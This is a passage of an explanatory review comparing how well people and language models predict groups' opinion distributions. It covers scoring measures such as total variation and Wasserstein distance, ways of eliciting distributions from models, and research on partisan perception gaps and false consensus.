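# Human baselines for predicting group opinion: how well people and language models estimate other groups' views

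## The task: predicting how a group's answers are spread

An opinion distribution is the share of a group that chooses each answer to a survey question. Researchers now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict these distributions for groups like women, Republicans or Japanese adults. In some studies, people do the same task so that researchers can compare the models' errors with people's.

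The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked respondents how important belief in God is for someone to count as good and moral. The answers were 54.8% "important" and 45.2% "not important". These percentages apply to that exact wording, because someone can easily call belief important without calling it necessary. When Pew asked in an international survey whether belief is *necessary*, half or more of the religious respondents in most of the countries said it is not.

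Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, use the "important" question to show what a test misses when it scores only the most common answer. A model that replies "important" gets full marks, even though 45% of respondents answered differently. Averages can also hide differences between people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared 11 models with the human participants in operations-management experiments. The models often got the direction of an effect right, but they did not reproduce how much people differ. In one experiment, the models' average was roughly right, but their answers were too tightly clustered around it.

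Predicting one particular person's answer is a different job again, and a harder one. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models guessing individual answers at best tied simple statistical baselines and usually lost to them, while the same models reproduced a group's overall spread quite well. (A distribution for each question still leaves out which answers go together in the same heads, which is why *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also compares the correlations between answers.)

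The people who want these predictions mostly run surveys or want an alternative to running them. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) mentions pre-testing a questionnaire before the expensive round with human respondents, filling social simulations with artificial respondents, and checking which groups' views a model represents. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) adds policy testing and market research.

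Much of the data comes from OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built from 15 polls from Pew's American Trends Panel and introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics from guns to privacy, typically with thousands of respondents per poll. Pew also records respondents' demographic details, so a separate distribution is available for each of 60 US groups. Each respondent has a survey weight that corrects for the kinds of people the sample has too many or too few of, and an option's share is the total weight of those who picked it. Predictions are scored against the resulting distribution, called the reference distribution.

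Santurkar and colleagues wanted to know whose views a model reflects, and they offered the dataset as a way to investigate that, not as a target to optimize. Later researchers turned it into a prediction test. Meister and colleagues drew 100 questions from a subset of 500 on which groups often disagree, so scores on their version measure performance on contentious American questions, not on survey questions in general.

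### Scoring a guess

Write $p_k$ for the true share of option $k$ and $q_k$ for the predicted share. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|.$$

The sum is halved because every point of share that a guess wrongly gives to one option is missing from another, so it is counted twice. The result runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap, and equals the fraction of the group that would have to switch answers for the guess to be correct. Meister and colleagues average it over questions and groups to measure distributional alignment, with a lower score meaning closer alignment.

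On the God question, someone who reasons that the United States is fairly religious might guess 70/30. Each option is then off by 15.2 points, so the score is 0.152. Someone with no idea who guesses 50/50 is off by 4.8 points on each option and scores 0.048. Putting everything on the majority answer scores 0.452.

So the person who knew which side was bigger did three times as badly as the person who knew nothing, because 50/50 was closer to the truth. A low score on an evenly split question is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. With two options, a 70/30 guess beats 50/50 only when the true majority is above 60%.

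The uniform baseline, which gives every option the same share, should be reported with every score. How hard it is to beat depends on how the true answers are spread. Meister and colleagues give three countries' answers to a four-option question on whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In Pakistan, 95% chose "morally unacceptable", and the uniform guess scores 0.70, where lower is better. British answers were spread mainly over "morally acceptable" and "not a moral issue", and the same guess scores 0.36. For Japan, it scores 0.42. Across the three datasets in their benchmark, the uniform guess averages 0.363. Putting everything on the most common answer averages 0.712, about twice as bad, even though it always identifies that answer correctly.

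A model that gives near-uniform answers can seem to represent a group well just because that group's answers are evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and corrected for the models' habit of favoring certain answer positions and labels. The corrected answers were close to uniform, and on average no closer to the census than a uniform guess, so the models seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Liu and colleagues more recently found a similar case with written predictions. Mongolia's answers in the World Values Survey are nearly uniform, and one model matched them second best among 66 countries and regions, although it had seen virtually no Mongolian text.

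One remedy is to build the baseline into the score. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a collection of 20 datasets of human answers, set the uniform guess at 0 and a perfect prediction at 100:

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(\text{people},\text{model})}{\mathrm{TV}(\text{people},\text{uniform})}\right).$$

In practice they divide by the average error of the uniform guess across the whole dataset, because on a question where people split exactly evenly that error is zero and the ratio is undefined. Ten of their 45 models scored below zero. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. Newer models beat the uniform guess by a wide margin on some material. On 59 Pew questions about the economy, Grief-Albert and colleagues measured an average error of 0.142 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.271 for the uniform guess.

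### Other distances

Machine learning researchers more often compare distributions with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, but it is infinite whenever the predicted share is zero for an option that somebody chose. The all-on-the-majority guess above scores 0.452 in total variation and infinity in KL. A crowd worker who types 0 beside an option that one respondent in a hundred picked would also score infinity in KL, and that single entry would make the worker's average across all questions infinite. Hu and colleagues chose total variation partly for this reason.

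KL's sensitivity to small shares can be useful. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026), which is about comparing models with each other, points out that KL picks up changes in rare outcomes, whereas total variation can saturate quickly when the differences are large. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL, tracked total variation closely in the *SimBench* data, with a correlation of 0.92, so the choice between those two matters little.

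The choice matters more when the options have an order. Suppose everybody in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "not at all". One prediction puts everyone on "a fair amount", the next step down. Another puts everyone on "not at all". Total variation gives both the worst possible score of 1, which, as Santurkar and colleagues argue, misrepresents how wrong they are. They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which charges for how far each bit of share has to travel. With neighboring options one step apart,

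$$W(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}|P_k-Q_k|,$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of the first $k$ options added together. The near miss now costs 1 and the far miss 3, or 1/3 and 1 after dividing by the largest possible distance.

The divided Wasserstein distance and total variation are equal when a question has only two options, as the God question does. Wasserstein distance also requires an ordering, which the alcohol question lacks because it includes the option "not a moral issue". When the options are ordered, the choice of measure can change which prediction scores better. Grief-Albert and colleagues pooled simulated answers from three models without chat training and compared the result with the uniform guess in 21 settings. The pooled answers did better than the uniform guess in 20 settings on Wasserstein distance and in 11 on total variation. The simulated answers tended to be close to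 the right option but not exactly on it.

### Getting a distribution out of a model

A persona prompt gives a language model only the name of the group, while a few-shot prompt also shows how the group answered similar questions. Researchers can then obtain a distribution from the model in three ways, which can give very different results for the same model.

The oldest method is to read the token probabilities. The prompt ends where an answer letter should come, and the researcher takes the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on, and rescales them to sum to one. This works tolerably for base models, which have only learned to continue text. In models trained to follow instructions, the probability tends to concentrate on one or two letters. Meister and colleagues told models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip, and the probability of "heads" was still far from the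 stated bias. On their survey questions, GPT-4's token probabilities had an average error of 0.550, much worse than the uniform guess. The method also has practical limits, since an answer may run over several tokens and many providers reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes.

Researchers can also sample answers and count them. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, the model writes a string of 30 letters as if 30 members of the group were answering. This is imprecise because even 30 random draws from the true distribution differ from it by 0.115 on average. More commonly, researchers call the model many times, each time with a different simulated person, and pool the answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show that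 answers can vary far too little from call to call. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they put the same survey question to the same simulated person 50 times, the answer was identical every time for 57% of the person-question pairs.

The third way is to ask for the percentages directly, for instance "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%", which is called a verbalized distribution. On 100 OpinionQA questions, Jang and colleagues got an error of 0.22 from one written distribution per question, compared with 0.46 from pooling the answers of a hundred simulated people. Hu and colleagues also found that written percentages were better than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model they tested both ways.

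The ranking does not always hold. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that models trained specifically on behavioral data tend to do better when sampled, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes training that brings a model's sampled answers much closer to a distribution stated in the prompt. A model can also write good percentages without answering that way itself. In tests by Liu and colleagues on the World Values Survey, the top answer in the written distribution differed from the top answer by token probability on 37% of questions.

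Only written percentages allow a comparison with people, because people don't produce token probabilities. A person could in principle make up answers for 30 Democrats, but the result would depend on both what they know about Democrats and how well they imitate randomness. Most adults can type a percentage beside each option, as the crowd workers did in the study by Meister and colleagues.

### What a human baseline is

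The human baseline is the score people get on the same task as the model. For opinion prediction, people estimate the same group's answers to the same questions as percentages, and their estimates are scored with the same distance measure. The score reflects the particular people tested and the conditions they worked under, and reports often omit those conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people and only one stated the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard from another field, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any differences between their test and the model's.

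The human baseline comes from people's estimates of how a group will answer, while their own answers are used to build the reference distribution. In the study by Meister and colleagues, crowd workers first answered each question for themselves and then estimated how a group would split. The best models in that study beat the baseline from those estimates by a modest margin. A single person's own answer does very badly as a prediction of the split. On the God question, it assigns the whole group to one option and scores 0.452 or 0.548, depending on which option the person chose.

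People also mistake agreement between annotators for a baseline. Two respondents picked at random would agree on the God question about 50% of the time ($0.548^2+0.452^2$). This figure measures how divided the public is and doesn't limit how well anyone can predict the division. Researchers studying essay grading have often made a similar mistake by treating the agreement between two human graders as the most a machine could reach. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that this limit is generally too low. Each grader's score is noisy, while a machine that predicts the average of the two scores has a less noisy target.

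The best achievable score is a third quantity that has to be worked out separately. For ratings of text, *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) estimates both how well a typical rater matches the consensus of the others and, as an upper bound, how well an ideal predictor could match the averaged ratings. In opinion surveys, the limit comes from sampling. Pew surveyed thousands of people rather than the whole country, so even a perfect predictor would show a small error, called the noise floor. The people in a study may fall well short of the best achievable score, and the gap can't be determined from their score alone.

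## Democrats and Republicans estimating each other's views

US partisans are the best-studied case of people predicting another group's views. Researchers were asking Americans to guess the other party's opinions long before anyone asked language models to do the same. The usual measure is the perception gap, the difference between the share of a group that people think holds a view and the share that actually holds it.

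Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019) ran the best-known of these studies, *The Perception Gap*, for More in Common, an organization that works against political division. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,100 US adults on November 7–10, 2018, just after the midterm elections. The 936 Democrats and 755 Republicans each said whether they agreed with seven statements. Then they saw the seven statements shown to the other party and answered, for each one, "What percentage of Democratic [Republican] voters do you think believe that" with a number from 0 to 100. The 409 independents gave estimates for both parties.

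Republicans said whether they agreed with mild statements, such as "Racism still exists in America". Democrats did the same for a mixture of mild statements and strong ones, such as "Most police are bad people". Yudkin and colleagues labeled one answer to each statement mainstream (racism exists, most police are not bad) and the other extreme. On average, 66% of Republicans gave the mainstream answer, but Democrats guessed 47%, a perception gap of 19 points. Republicans guessed that 44% of Democrats gave the mainstream answer, but 71% did, a gap of 27 points. Independents were off by 13 points about Republicans and 20 about Democrats. Yudkin and colleagues warn that the Republicans' larger gap doesn't show they are worse at guessing, because the two parties were guessing about different statements.

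On a two-option question, total variation distance is the difference between the guessed share and the true one. Under the uniform baseline, which answers 50% to every question, the average error would have been 17 points about Republicans and 21 about Democrats. Both parties did worse than this, with Democrats' average guesses about Republicans off by 19 points and Republicans' average guesses about Democrats off by 27. Individual respondents must on average have done at least as badly, because averaging people's guesses can cancel errors but not increase them.

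The guesses also varied little from statement to statement. Republicans' real agreement ranged from 46% to 85%, but Democrats' average guess stayed between 41% and 52%. Their guess was 33 points too low for "properly controlled immigration can be good for America", which 85% of Republicans accept, and 1 point off for whether Donald Trump is a flawed person, which 48% accept. People who are unsure and stay near the middle of the scale would produce this pattern without believing anything bad about the other party. The mainstream answer was the majority answer to 12 of the 14 statements, so answering 50% to every statement would give a gap of 16 points for Democrats and 21 for Republicans. The remaining 3 and 6 points of the actual gaps need another explanation.

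The most political respondents gave estimates too far below 50% to come from hedging. Progressive Activists, the most left-wing of More in Common's seven segments of Americans, guessed that 33% of Republicans hold mainstream views. Devoted Conservatives guessed that 36% of Democrats do.

### Engagement, media and education

Gaps were larger among people who were more politically engaged. The segments at the two ends of the political spectrum had an average gap of 29 points, and everyone else averaged 16. The Politically Disengaged, who also have the least education, had the smallest gap, at 10 points. People who follow public affairs "most of the time" had a gap of 28 points, compared with 10 for those who do so "only now and then". The average gap was 29 points among respondents who had shared political content on social media in the past year and 18 among those who hadn't.

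Most of the 13 kinds of news source in the survey were associated with a larger gap, even after adjustment for income, education, age, gender, ideology and partisanship. Regular users of Breitbart or the Drudge Report had gaps 11 points larger than other people's, and readers of sites such as Slate and the Huffington Post had gaps 8 points larger. Network television news was the only source associated with a smaller gap, by 6 points. Yudkin and colleagues point out that people with distorted views may simply prefer certain outlets.

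Among Democrats, the gap was 9 points for those without a high school diploma and 34 for those with a postgraduate degree, while among Republicans it hardly changed (35 and 31). The 9-point figure is based on very few people, since only 3% of the Democrats, or about 28 respondents, had no diploma. Across all Democrats, the correlation between education and the gap was a modest 0.19. More educated Democrats were also more likely to say that most of their friends share their politics, which may partly explain the pattern. Yudkin and colleagues also conclude that higher education itself helps distort Democrats' picture of Republicans, because the link remained after adjusting for income, ideology, age and gender, but a single survey can't establish that education is a cause.

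It is also unclear whether the disengaged are the most accurate, as the report describes them. The gap averages each person's seven errors in a way that lets overestimates and underestimates cancel. This must be so because the party averages of 19 and 27 equal the difference between the mean guess and the truth, and they would be higher if opposite errors did not cancel. For example, a guess 30 points too high on one statement offsets a guess 30 points too low on another. The small gap among disengaged people therefore means that, on average, they overestimate the other side's extremity less, but their individual guesses could still be far off.

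### How far apart the parties seem

Levendusky and Malhotra (2014) asked a random sample of Americans to place the "average Democratic voter" and the "average Republican voter" on seven-point scales. Pacific Standard's *(Mis)perceiving Political Polarization* gives the figures for 510 respondents. Democrats put themselves at 3.4 on average and Republicans at 4.5, where 4 is the middle. Respondents placed typical Democrats at 2.9 and typical Republicans at 5.1, a gap of 2.2 points, which is twice the actual gap of 1.1. On cuts to the capital gains tax, they overestimated the gap by 84%.

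Most of the error was in estimates of the other party. Democrats placed Republicans nearly a point too far to the right but were only slightly off about fellow Democrats. Similarly, Republicans placed Democrats too far to the left but were only slightly off about fellow Republicans.

Levendusky and Malhotra also ran an experiment on media coverage, which gives better evidence of its effects than a survey can. They randomly assigned people to read news accounts of either a polarized or a moderate electorate. Those who read about polarization then placed typical voters of the two parties further apart, so such coverage can cause misperception, at least right after reading.

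*Perceived Political Polarization* (2015) draws on more than thirty years of data from the American National Election Study, an academic survey, and reports that people consistently overestimated how far apart Democrats and Republicans were. Those who saw the widest divide were also the most likely to have voted, donated to a campaign or tried to persuade others.

These results depend partly on whom respondents have in mind. Druckman, Klar and colleagues write in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* that the words "Democrats" or "Republican Party" make people think of politically engaged ideologues, who are unlike most of the party's voters. A respondent might describe activists accurately and still score badly against a sample of ordinary voters. Levendusky and Malhotra guarded against this by asking about the average voter. *The Perception Gap* also asked about voters. Both still found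 large errors, so the wording can't be the whole cause, although people may still picture activists when asked about voters.

### Who people think belongs to each party

For *The Parties in our Heads* (2017), Ahler and Sood asked 1,000 Americans in March 2015 to estimate what percentage of each party's supporters belong to each of four groups that people associate with that party.

| Group | True share | Democrats' average guess | Republicans' average guess |
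|---|---|---|---|
| **Among Democrats** | | | |
| Black | 23.9% | 39.4% | 46.4% |
| Union members | 10.5% | 36.8% | 43.5% |
| Gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3% | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 24.5% | 35.7% |
| **Among Republicans** | | | |
| Earn over $250,000 | 2.2% | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Evangelical | 34.3% | 43.7% | 43.2% |
| Southern | 35.7% | 44.4% | 39.7% |
| Aged 65 or over | 21.3% | 44.2% | 38.3% |

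People were also wrong about their own party, though usually less wrong than about the other party. People more interested in politics tended to make larger errors. For seven of the eight groups, those who followed the news most closely had the most exaggerated beliefs.

Ahler and Sood put the average overestimate at 342%, but it falls to about 157% without one group, Republicans who earn over $250,000. So few Republicans earn that much that the sample's average guess of 38% was too high by more than 1,600%. In percentage points, the average overestimate was about 20. The average guesses were much more accurate than the uniform baseline, which would have been off by 32 points because most of these groups are small.

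People's beliefs about who belongs to a party are related to their beliefs about its supporters' opinions. In a California survey, respondents with the most exaggerated beliefs about the Democratic Party's composition estimated the share of Democrats taking liberal positions 13 points higher than those with the least exaggerated beliefs. When Ahler and Sood told partisans the other party's true composition, the partisans came to see its supporters as less extreme.

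### Cheering, arithmetic and pay

Survey respondents may not believe their own estimates of the other party's views. A Democrat who dislikes Republicans loses nothing by entering an insulting guess, and researchers would count that guess as a misperception. Paying respondents for accuracy gives them a reason to report what they believe.

Ahler and Sood tested whether paying for accuracy changed the guesses of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The survey paid 25 cents, and some participants could earn another 5 cents for each guess within five percentage points of the truth, which could nearly triple their earnings. The bonus didn't significantly change the average guess for any of the eight groups. The average guess for the share of Democrats who belong to a union was 36.5% without the bonus and 35.6% with it, and the guess for the share of Republicans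 who are rich rose from 31.5% to 34.9%. However, each condition had fewer than 100 people and each average had a margin of error of about five points, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

Trouble with percentages didn't explain much of the error either. When people guess the shares of categories that don't overlap, such as Black, white, Latino and other, their guesses often add up to more than 100%. Ahler and Sood therefore had some participants divide the whole party into such categories, with shares that had to sum to 100%. This reduced the typical error of 23 points by about 2 points. Other participants used sliders that started at each group's share of the US population, which made their guesses less accurate.

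Giving people more time helped more. In an experiment in Ahler and Sood's *Measuring Perceptions of Numerical Strength of Salient and Stereotypical Groups*, half the participants had ten seconds to answer each question, and the rest had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. With no bonus for accuracy, the average overestimate was 19.7 points in the hurried group and 15.5 in the other. The slower group showed no sign of looking up answers.

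Carlson and Hill, in *How Accurate Are Beliefs About the Politics of Others?*, found that paying participants for accuracy improved their estimates modestly. Participants judged how likely it was that particular respondents to the American National Election Study had voted for Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton in 2016. They made a first guess, then revised it as they learned facts about the person one at a time. Their estimates were off by less than five points on average. Both sides still overestimated support for their own candidate, Clinton voters by 3.5 points and Trump voters by 8.6.

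The small errors are consistent with the large ones in *The Perception Gap*. Participants here knew the result of a close election, and learning only a person's party moved their guesses about 30 points toward the truth. Few people have similar information about how many Republicans think sexism still exists.

### Which issues produce the errors

Victoria Parker, a psychologist writing in *The Atlantic*, reports that partisans are fairly accurate about the other side's views on standard policy questions such as taxes and health care, but much less accurate on culture-war issues. Conservatives estimated that 63% of liberals would ban controversial speakers from college campuses, while only a third of liberals agreed even slightly with such a ban. Liberals estimated that 57% of conservatives are hostile to immigrants, but the actual figure was 22%. The research includes five studies with 4,993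 people, according to an abstract on the Election Law Blog. Its samples came from online platforms and don't exactly match the country's population.

Rare views leave more room for overestimation, so some difference between the two kinds of issue would appear even if people guessed at random. But both of these guesses are above 50%, higher than hedging toward the middle would produce, so these respondents seem to believe that a minority view is the majority one. The evidence on ordinary policy is less consistent than Parker's summary suggests, since Levendusky and Malhotra found the 84% exaggeration on a tax question. However, that percentage is relative to the real distance between the parties, so the error could be small if the parties are close.

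Estimates of the other party's views on violence and democracy are also far off. The Bulwark's *Is the Other Party “the Enemy”?* reports a 2024 More in Common survey, conducted after the assassination attempt on Donald Trump, in which Democrats guessed that 47% of Republicans would agree that violence against Democrats was now justified. The actual figure was 13%. Because the guess is close to 50%, it could reflect either alarm or uncertainty. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* describes two studies in which both parties rated the importance of democratic features, such as elections free of fraud, at about 90 out of 100. Democrats expected their own party's ratings to be 32 points higher than Republicans' in one study and 39 in the other, but the real differences were under 2 points.

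*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, July 2026) asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans about buying environmentally friendly products, using six items on a five-point scale. Each participant also estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by 1.49 standard deviations, while Republicans were off by only 0.24 about Democrats. Democrats thought the typical Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican mildly supported them.

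In *The Perception Gap*, Republicans made the larger errors, and Democrats were almost exactly right about Republicans' concern over climate change (44% guessed, 46% actual). The later study used a different year, different respondents, different questions and a different kind of estimate, so it doesn't settle which party understands the other better. But it suggests that accuracy on one environmental question is a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

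Lira Luttges and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the same items, telling it to answer as a typical member of each party. As a Republican it averaged 3.08, while real Republicans averaged 3.73, an error of 0.61 standard deviations. As a Democrat it averaged 4.58, while real Democrats averaged 4.15, an error of 0.56 standard deviations. GPT-4o estimated Republicans' views much more accurately than Democrats did, but it estimated Democrats' views less accurately than Republicans did. The researchers read the model's answers from its token probabilities, a method that often works poorly for chat models, so written estimates might have been different.

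After talking for ten minutes with the chatbot playing a member of the other party, participants' estimates were 0.39 points more accurate on the five-point scale. Democrats' estimates started out less accurate and improved more. The chatbot's portrayal of a Republican was exaggerated, but it was still closer to Republicans' actual views than Democrats' initial estimates were.

### One number or a whole distribution

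Nearly all of these studies collect a single percentage or position. *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes* (Dias, Lelkes and Pearl, 2024) came much closer to the task now given to language models. Across five studies, 9,405 participants placed 20 tokens on an 11-point scale to show where 20 Democrats or 20 Republicans would stand on abortion, border control or guns. The tokens form a coarse opinion distribution, in steps of 5%.

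In the sample of 2,069 people that resembled the US population, participants did not consistently exaggerate the other party's average position. Democrats' guesses about Republicans were off by 0.07 points on average and Republicans' guesses about Democrats by 0.02, because too-extreme and too-moderate guesses were about equally common. But participants underestimated how much views varied within each party. The distributions they guessed had less than half the real standard deviation, and they were nearly as wrong about their own party as about the other.

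Underestimating how much a group's answers vary greatly worsens a guess's score when the score covers the whole distribution. If the answers form a bell curve, a bell-curve guess with the right average but half the right standard deviation has a total variation distance of 0.32 from the true distribution. The same guess would get a perfect score in a study that asked only for the average.

How the question is asked also affects how much people exaggerate the distance between the parties. In a separate experiment, Dias and colleagues randomly assigned people to place tokens or to give one number for each party. People who gave single numbers put the parties 5.7 to 6.4 points apart, and those who placed tokens put them 4.8 to 5.2 apart. The real distance was 3.0 to 3.7. Asking for one number added about a point, possibly because extreme partisans come to mind first (participants also tended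 to place their most extreme tokens first). Asking about "most" partisans rather than the "average" one made no difference. Even with tokens, these participants overestimated the distance by more than a point. They came from an online convenience sample, so the accurate averages in the more representative sample may not hold for people who usually take such studies.

In the same experiment, some participants could earn money for accurate distributions. Payment made the estimated averages less extreme in some cases, by up to 1.8 points, but didn't change the estimated spread. People who were better with numbers were also no more likely to get the spread right. Some of the exaggeration in unpaid answers is therefore probably partisan cheering or carelessness, but people seem to really believe that the spread is narrow.

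Dias and colleagues also added up everyone's tokens, and the combined curves looked far more accurate than the typical participant's. One person puts nearly all the Republicans at one point and another puts them elsewhere, so the pooled distribution is wide. However, pooling removes only the errors that people don't share. In *The Perception Gap*, most people erred in the same direction, and even the average of several hundred guesses was less accurate than a guess of 50%.

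## Why people misjudge other groups

Partisan guesses are a small part of the research on what people believe about each other. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) pooled 81 papers, mainly from economics, in which people outside the laboratory guessed something about others. For instance, Saudi husbands judged other men's support for women working outside the home. The papers contain 434 separate perceptions and just over a million observations, and 53 of the papers supplied enough data for the main calculations.

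### How common the errors are

Some of the papers asked for percentages and others for incomes or positions on a scale, so Bursztyn and Yang counted any guess within half a standard deviation of the truth as correct. More than half the respondents got that close on only 20% of the perceptions, and over three-quarters missed on more than 30%. The standard is easy to meet for incomes, which vary so much that nearly everyone counts as correct on a few of those questions. Bursztyn and Yang also acknowledge that journals may prefer studies in which people are wrong, so the figures may not hold for beliefs that nobody has studied.

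Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the errors. Paying people for accuracy didn't systematically change how many were right, and careless guesses should fall about equally on both sides of the truth. But Bursztyn and Yang found more than 1.5 times as many people on one side as on the other in about 80% of cases, and more than 2.5 times as many in almost half. In Europe, three people overestimate the share of immigrants for every one who underestimates it, and in the United States more than eleven do.

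Eight of the papers asked the same question about the respondents' own group and about another group (the out-group). On more than half of these questions, more people were right about their own group than about the out-group. Guesses about the out-group also varied more and were more lopsided. Bursztyn and Yang counted how many people came close, not how far off everyone was, so this comparison doesn't directly support their description of out-group misperceptions as "much larger". It also relies heavily on Democrats and Republicans, the subject of five of the eight papers.

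In 17 papers, researchers also recorded the respondents' own answers. People usually thought their own views and habits were more common than people who didn't share them did. Among students at a Swiss university, for example, donating to a charitable fund had a correlation of 0.38 with students' estimates of the share of others who had donated. When people judged an out-group, the correlation was negative, because they tended to think of the other group as their opposite.

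Correcting people's misperceptions moved their beliefs in the intended direction in every experiment but one, and at least halfway to the truth in about 40% of the studies. Behavior changed less, especially when researchers measured it later. In an immigration experiment with immediate measurement, the correction persuaded 23% of those not already persuaded. In an Italian experiment on politicians' ideology, where researchers waited more than a week to measure the effect, it persuaded 0.4%. The two studies differ in many ways besides timing, so the delay may not be the cause.

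### When the whole crowd is wrong

The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana asked a nationally representative sample of 943 Americans how public opinion had changed over the decades. Each person saw 20 of 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and immigration, and estimated how the public had answered them in the earliest and latest available polls, which were at least ten years apart.

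People's average estimate of how public opinion had changed was wrong on 98% of the questions. Lack of knowledge alone should not produce this result, because the errors would mostly cancel out in the average. With about 370 guesses per question, even a miss of a few points could count as an error, so the 98% figure makes people look worse than they were. But many of the misses were large. More than half the time, people were wrong about whether a minority view had become a majority view or the reverse. On 20% of the questions, they had the direction of change wrong. For example, they thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, when it had fallen. On another 57%, they had the direction right but exaggerated the change.

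Experience didn't make people better at judging how attitudes had changed. Older people were no more accurate than younger ones, however far back the question went, and women were no better than men at judging changes in attitudes about gender. Supporters and opponents of a view made nearly the same errors about it. Mastroianni and Dana concluded that people were all relying on the same stereotype, that the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal. In a second study, participants also said what they could tell about a person's politics from each answer. They overestimated the liberal shift most on the questions they thought were most closely related to being liberal or conservative.

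Immigration was an exception, because people thought attitudes toward it had hardened when they had softened. They may have taken Donald Trump's election as better evidence than the stereotype.

### Confident guesses about opponents

Payne, Bird and Catmur tested whether people know when they are wrong about others, in *Poorer representation of minds underpins less accurate mental state inference for out-groups* (2024). Their 256 American participants saw how a stranger had answered one political statement and predicted the stranger's answer to another. Strangers who agreed with the participant on the first statement counted as in-group, and those who disagreed counted as out-group. According to Nautilus' *We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents* (2024), participants were right just over half the time about the in-group and 39% of the time about the out-group, but they estimated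 their chances of being right at 74% and 72%.

Participants were predicting one person's exact answer on a five-point scale, not the distribution of a group's opinions. A random guess would be right 20% of the time, so 39% reflects some understanding of people they disagreed with. Lack of interest doesn't explain the lower score. King's College London's *People are consistently and confidently wrong about those with opposing views* (2024) reports that participants could look at up to five more of the stranger's answers. They did so at least as often when the stranger disagreed with them, but their predictions were still poor.

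People's confidence in their judgments about their opponents is a poor guide to accuracy. *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* (Payne, Bird and Catmur, 2025) tested 142 people and found a weak positive correlation between confidence and accuracy for the out-group, at about 0.16, and a stronger one for the in-group, at about 0.32. This doesn't support the claim in an earlier paper, *People are overconfident in their ability to predict the beliefs of those...* (Payne and Catmur, 2024), that the more confident people were about someone in the out-group, the more likely they were to be wrong. The 2025 study did again find lower accuracy for the out-group (38%, compared with 44%) and nearly equal confidence (71 and 73 out of 100).

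The follow-up's design also made the out-group harder to predict. The researchers chose strangers who had given the most common answers, so participants disagreed with a stranger mainly when their own view was less common. They also chose pairs of statements whose answers were correlated. Participants who always predicted their own opinion would therefore tend to be right about the in-group and wrong about the out-group, and some of the gap may come from that habit.

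Learning the right answers for eight strangers lowered participants' confidence but didn't make them more accurate about other people. In a second experiment with 90 people, the researchers told participants which predictions were wrong and let them try again. Participants became more accurate about those same strangers, but guessing alone would produce some improvement. Someone who got 45% right at first and then picked at random from the four remaining answers for each one they had missed would reach 59%.

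### Projecting one's own view

People tend to give higher estimates of how common a view is when they hold it themselves. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. Ross, Greene and House demonstrated it in 1977 by asking students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Those who agreed thought about 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused thought about 33% would agree.

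The name suggests a mistake, but Robyn Dawes argued that projection can be rational, because a person's own answer is evidence about the group they belong to. Suppose someone knows nothing about how common a view is and considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. They then observe one member of the group, themselves, who holds the view. By Bayes' rule, the probability density for the share $p$ becomes $2p$, and the best estimate is

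$$\int_0^1 p\cdot 2p\,dp=\frac{2}{3}.$$

By the same reasoning, a person who doesn't hold the view should estimate one third. The two estimates are 33 points apart, slightly more than in the sandwich-board study, although neither person has made a logical error. Stephen Hoch found in 1987 that many people predicting others' attitudes would have done better if they had relied more on their own attitudes.

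People do seem to guess that about two thirds of others agree with them, almost regardless of the truth. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of what people understand by words such as the names of animals and politicians, participants predicted how many others would answer as they had. They guessed about two thirds even when practically nobody agreed with them, and their predictions rose only when actual agreement was above roughly 80%. By Dawes's argument, two thirds is what a person with no other information should guess, though the match may be a coincidence.

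Projection becomes an error when people have better information and still favor their own answer. Krueger and Clement showed in 1994 that people give their own response more weight than that of another randomly chosen group member, even though each is a single observation. Projection can't explain why the correlation between people's own views and their guesses turns negative for out-groups.

### Judging from the people one knows

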